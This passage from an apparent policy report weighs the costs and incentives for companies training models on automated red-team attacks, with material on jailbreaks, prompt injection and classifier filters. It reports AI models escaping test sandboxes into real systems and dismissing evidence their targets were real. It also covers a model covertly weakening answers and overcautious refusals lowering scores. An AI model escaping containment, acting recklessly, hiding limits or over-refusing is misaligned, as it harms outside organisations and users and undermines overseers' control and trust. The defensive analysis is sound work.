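| Writer of good answers | Produces text for fine-tuning | This is training on its outputs, which the terms may restrict |
| Defender | Answers the attacks and learns from them | The company cannot change the weights itself |

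A method that works in a research paper may be unavailable to a business. Yu and colleagues trained their attacker on text from Gemini, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1's verdicts as rewards. Researchers may have permissions that a small company lacks, and it is not always clear whether a product such as an e-mail assistant competes with the provider's model.

A company can avoid this problem by using only open-weight models, as Liu and colleagues did for their defender and judge. It would still have to follow the models' licences, but it would not depend on a provider's approval for each run. However, the open models it can afford to run may be weaker attackers and judges.

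If the assistant itself runs on a closed model, the company can attack it only as far as the provider allows. The company cannot use search methods such as GCG directly, because they need access to the weights. It also may not be able to see the probability of each word, which GPT-Red often can.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, someone else could remove its safety training for far less than the developer spent on it. A project listed by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions.

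### Trusted access, shared computers and hosted services

Trusted-access programmes mainly help with refusals, because they give approved users fuller answers than the public gets. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of OpenAI's TAC programme receive more detailed answers to security questions. A specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, can also test a planned attack on a computer system by simulating it. OpenAI plans to keep reserving GPT-5.6's most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders.

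The e-mail company could use such a programme to test the software around its assistant. But permission to research cyberattacks may not cover attacks involving fraud or self-harm, and it does not automatically cover training another model on the results.

OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models. This could help them draft scoring rules and test scenarios, but it doesn't include access to the weights, and it doesn't help small businesses.

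Shared clusters reduce what researchers spend on processors. The Center for AI Safety offers researchers free use of a cluster with 256 A100s, along with technical support. The cluster can handle any of the small experiments in the hardware table, and it has already supported well-known work on automated attacks, including the study that introduced GCG. However, the whole cluster would need about 114 days to match the 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI used for its work on universal jailbreaks.

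However, few people can use the cluster. The Center for AI Safety accepts new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder, according to an undated page on its website. Its *New Project Approval Form* limits each job to 48 hours unless staff approve more, and gives lower priority to jobs that need many processors. Early-career researchers typically get more limited access. AdvGame's longest runs would just fit the time limit on H200s but probably exceed it on the slower A100s.

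A shared cluster also helps with one of the smaller costs, the processors for retraining. The e-mail company could probably afford enough of them to retrain a small model, but it would have more trouble paying for long agent runs and for people to design and check them.

A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could employ specialists in dangerous subjects and keep a set of tests that no developer has trained on. Small developers could then have their results checked without hiring a biologist or a weapons expert. But an institute with limited staff would have to choose whom to help, and a company with a modest e-mail product might wait a long time behind the makers of the most capable models.

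A hosted service could spread the cost of a strong attacker across many customers. If training one cost $2 million and 200 developers split the bill evenly, each would pay $10,000. The service could also employ people to check findings, so customers wouldn't have to hire their own. The e-mail company would still have to write its policy, build the simulated inbox and pay for its assistant's runs. But it would no longer need to train an attacker or find a model that doesn't refuse to act as one, so a hosted service would probably help it more than free processors would.

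## Why a company might still decline

A company could have the money, staff and permissions for an attack-and-defence loop and still leave it out of training. Readers of its safety reports may not be able to tell, because a report can describe thousands of attacks on a model without making clear whether the developer trained on any of them.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The fullest evidence that OpenAI also trained on attacks is in its separate account of GPT-Red, where it explains that human red teaming finds valuable attacks but cannot supply the quantity or variety that training needs. Google made a similar disclosure about Gemini 2.5, while Meta has published only research experiments.

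Anthropic's record of adopting these methods is mixed. Its early 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentioned automated red teaming only as a possible future way to improve the classifiers' training data. By that autumn, Anthropic was using Anvil to test new versions of its classifiers. But it lists automated post-training of production-grade models as a subject for further study, which suggests that its repair agents were not yet a routine part of training.

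If a smaller company or a developer of open-weight models reports only tests, or publishes no safety report, outsiders can't tell whether it trains on attacks. It may do so but have nobody free to write about it, or it may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. It may also do no such training. Nobody can therefore estimate an adoption rate from these gaps in reporting.

The reasons for declining are also easier to infer than to observe. Most of the evidence below comes from decisions about other safeguards, so it shows that the pressures are real, but not that a particular company rejected a red-team and blue-team training loop because of them.

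### Slower releases

A loop takes time to run, and a bad result near the end may force the developer to repeat some of the training. Suppose a new version of the e-mail assistant would bring in an extra $100,000 a month. A six-week delay in releasing it would cost $150,000, more than the $110,000 token bill in the earlier agent example.

Safety work can delay a release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

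Each new training environment also needs checking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. An attack-and-defence loop would add more environments to check.

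The loop does not have to delay other work, since OpenAI and Google mixed attack training into their ordinary post-training. A jailbreak discovered after release can also cause delays. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

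Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do. It had also doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, so more preparation might not have prevented the suspension.

### Refusals that customers notice

Complaints about refusals are well documented too. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a backlash within hours of the launch. Much of the anger was about secrecy, because Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. But even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic and praised the model, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

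Refusals can also lower a model's published scores. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that counted Fable 5's refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, dropping it from second place to 94th.

These complaints concerned filters and hidden limits. A loop could provoke similar ones if it taught the model to refuse harmless requests, as AdvGame taught its Llama defender to do. The developer can reduce that risk by rewarding useful answers and measuring refusals before release. It can also correct an overcautious safeguard after release, as Anthropic did with an August update that made Fable 5 pass about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

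### Benefits that buyers cannot see

If the e-mail assistant ignores a malicious message, its user may never know. A buyer can compare two assistants' summaries in ten minutes but cannot easily tell which one would resist an attacker, so the company might expect no extra sales from a more robust model. This is conjecture, though buyers do lack a common measure. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is.

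Anthropic and several partners are working on a scale from 0 to 4. The draft that Anthropic published combines four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find it

The scale would help people compare known jailbreaks, but a buyer could not use it to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Outside competitions such as Gray Swan's are more useful for that. The e-mail company could also let a customer's security staff attack a trial inbox.

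### Rivals who skip the cost

A company that runs the loop may lose sales to one that releases sooner. Suppose two companies sell similar assistants, and running the loop costs each company $200,000. If only one company skips it, that company takes $300,000 of sales from the other. Each company that skips it also causes incidents that cost each of the two companies $200,000 in lost trust. The table gives the first company's gain or loss.

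| First company's choice | Rival runs the loop | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the loop | −$200,000 | −$700,000 |
| Skips it | +$100,000 | −$400,000 |

The first company does better by skipping the loop, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip it and lose $400,000 each. If both had run it, they would have lost only $200,000 each.

The result depends on who pays for the incidents. If a company that skipped the loop suffered $600,000 of damage from its own incidents and its rival suffered none, running the loop would be the better choice in both columns.

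A general worry is that competition leads companies to skip safety work. Anthropic writes of a need to guard against "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" and supports coordination across the industry. But it is conjecture that competition has stopped any company from training on attacks, and OpenAI and Google both trained on them while competing with each other. A rule that applied equally to all developers would remove much of the advantage of skipping the work.

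### Records of known faults

A cautious executive might prefer not to create an attack log because it could become evidence against the company. A good log records what failed, when, and in which version of the model. If the e-mail company found in March that its assistant could leak invoices, released it in April and suffered a leak in June, a customer's lawyer could use the log to argue that the company knew about the danger.

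Such records have been used in political disputes. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic using the company's own account of security incidents during testing. The letter notes that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and quotes Anthropic's description of how a model talked itself out of a correct conclusion. This is evidence that such records can do a company political harm, but the fear that red-team logs will decide a court case remains conjecture in this report.

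Avoiding tests would not necessarily protect the company. A court may ask what a careful developer should have known, and the company can also use a log to show that it found a fault, repaired it and tested the repair. A company is in the weakest position if it records a serious fault and does nothing about it. A company that starts a loop therefore needs someone with the authority to delay a release or formally accept a known risk.

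### A filter instead of retraining

A developer may also decline to retrain its main model because a safeguard classifier is quicker to change. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, announced in February 2025, show how this works:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of rules about content. The rules might allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but forbid one for mustard gas.
2. Claude uses the rules to write many example prompts and answers, both harmless and harmful.
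3. The developer adds variety by translating examples and rewriting some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developer trains one classifier to screen what users write and another to screen what the model writes.

To cover a new attack, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The main model stays the same.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge that year, no one got past the filters on all eight questions in the first five days. Four of the 339 participants counted in the results later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

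The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, judges each answer together with the request that produced it. This makes it easier to catch a user who has the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings". To save computing power, a very small classifier called a probe first checks the main model's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more computing power, so a false alarm from the probe does not automatically cause a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the final system uses one fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design that used the more demanding classifier throughout.

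| Measure | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% of requests |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One in the public challenge | None in 1,700 hours of red teaming |

The Fable 5 suspension shows how quickly a company can change a filter. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Waiting to fix a problem in the next model can take much longer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 was four months (The Hacker News, 2026), though a developer could retrain an existing model sooner.

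A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its biological safeguards for eleven months. Training changes the model itself, so its effects remain even when traffic doesn't pass through a filter.

Filters may also work better against some attacks than others. Weapon-making instructions look dangerous in almost any setting, but "send the invoices to this address" could be a normal request or an attack. Distinguishing the two would require knowing who wrote the sentence and what the user had asked for. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover fraud and scams, which are among the most likely threats to an e-mail assistant.

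A company that chooses a filter still needs automated attacks. The filter can take the defender's place in the loop, as Anthropic's work with Anvil shows.

### Why this fails for open weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot make people use a filter. Users can also remove trained refusals cheaply, as the Llama 2 project showed. Such a developer might reasonably conclude that expensive jailbreak training would do little to stop a determined criminal.

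That argument is much weaker for prompt injection. The e-mail company and its customers do not want the model to obey hidden instructions in incoming messages, so they have no reason to remove its resistance. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore help many businesses by training it against injection, even if the developer could do little about deliberate misuse.

Scale, which supplies training data and red teaming, found a large gap in refusals of harmful cyber requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested six unnamed models with 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attack capability and using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model counted an answer as a violation if it helped with an attack and was specific enough to act on.

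The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Scale sells red teaming to AI developers and other clients, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such tests matter.

The comparison does not show why the models differed. The closed models may have had more safety training or better filters, or the developer of the open-weight model may have chosen to permit more security work. Each prompt was a single message, so the test provides little evidence about how the models handle attackers who adapt over a conversation, or about their resistance to prompt injection.

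### The danger of running capable attackers

A company may also worry that an automated attacker will damage real systems. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private partly because of its capabilities, but private tests can still go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

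Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. In a later assessment, it found a fourth incident and revised that view, concluding that the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and acted recklessly to finish the task. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

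All these incidents happened during cyber evaluations, in which the models' task was to break into systems, not in a defensive training loop. An attacker that can only rewrite one message in a simulated inbox has far less reach. The danger increases if the attacker can run code, or if the defender has live tools and could use them to carry out an attack that fools it.

Anthropic paused some evaluations and training environments while it added several kinds of containment:

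- **Live blocking.** A classifier looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- **Stronger isolation.** Anthropic moved high-risk internal cyber tests to better-protected environments and asked models to look for weaknesses in them.
- **Rules for outside testers.** By default, a cyber test should have no internet access, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a way out.
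- **Clear limits.** Each prompt should say which targets and actions the exercise allows. An instruction not to use the internet is safer than a statement that there is no internet, because that statement may be false.

For training, Anthropic modified the live classifier so that the model would not learn to evade it. Some high-risk training environments stayed paused until people could review them.

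Reading a model's reasoning afterwards is a weaker protection. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors of this kind missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. The e-mail company should therefore focus mainly on keeping the attacker and the simulated inbox away from the internet and real accounts.

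### Customers and insurers

Developers have a stronger commercial reason to defend against prompt injection than against many jailbreaks, because the victim is often the paying customer. If a stranger's e-mail makes the assistant send out a customer's private invoices, that customer may cancel, demand compensation or warn others. As in the example of the two rivals, a loop is more attractive when a company that skips it suffers most of the damage.

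OpenAI seems to expect buyers to care about security. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol is its most robust model yet against prompt injection, with a sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct attacks. Large customers could ask for such results before signing a contract, or insist on testing the product themselves.

Insurers could require attack tests as a condition of cover, or charge less to companies that fix the flaws they find. This is conjecture, and an insurer would first need a test that predicts losses. A low attack success rate on a public list of prompts would be a poor basis for setting a premium.

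### What laws and commitments require

The EU AI Act requires testing for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It is more specific about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from very capable models that could affect the whole EU market or society. Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". According to Recital 114, an explanatory passage of the Act, the testing can be internal or external and should happen particularly before the model first goes on the market.

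Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also choose other methods, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The safety measures that the code tells providers to consider include training a model to refuse harmful requests and releasing it to a limited group first, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

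The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) could still indirectly encourage training on automated attacks. It says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If such training became standard practice, a provider that didn't use it might have to show that its own approach worked as well.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with six large AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also promise to fix the problems they find. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not set up a common auditor or a single way of testing.

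An executive order from June 2026 created a separate voluntary scheme. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains that companies may give the government access to frontier models for thirty days before release, so officials can look for cybersecurity threats.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Testing | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
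| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Required | The provider must reduce systemic risks but can choose how |
| EU code of practice | Providers of such models that sign it | Part of the commitment | Training refusals is one option to consider |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal and external checks | The companies promise to fix problems |
| June 2026 executive order | Companies that volunteer | Government access before release | Officials and companies address cyber threats |

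None of these four measures requires a developer to train its model on the attacks it finds. A new filter, restricted access or a delayed release could also count as a repair. In the Fable 5 case, for example, the government lifted its controls after Anthropic retrained a classifier.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report incidents. These duties give developers reasons to find and fix faults but do not prescribe how. Under any state measure, including Illinois's SB 315, a duty to assess or report risks does not in itself require a developer to train on the findings.

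The ten-person e-mail company is too small to be covered by the RAISE Act and is almost certainly outside the EU's systemic-risk rules. Unless a customer's contract requires attack testing or repairs, the company will probably decide for itself whether to run a loop.
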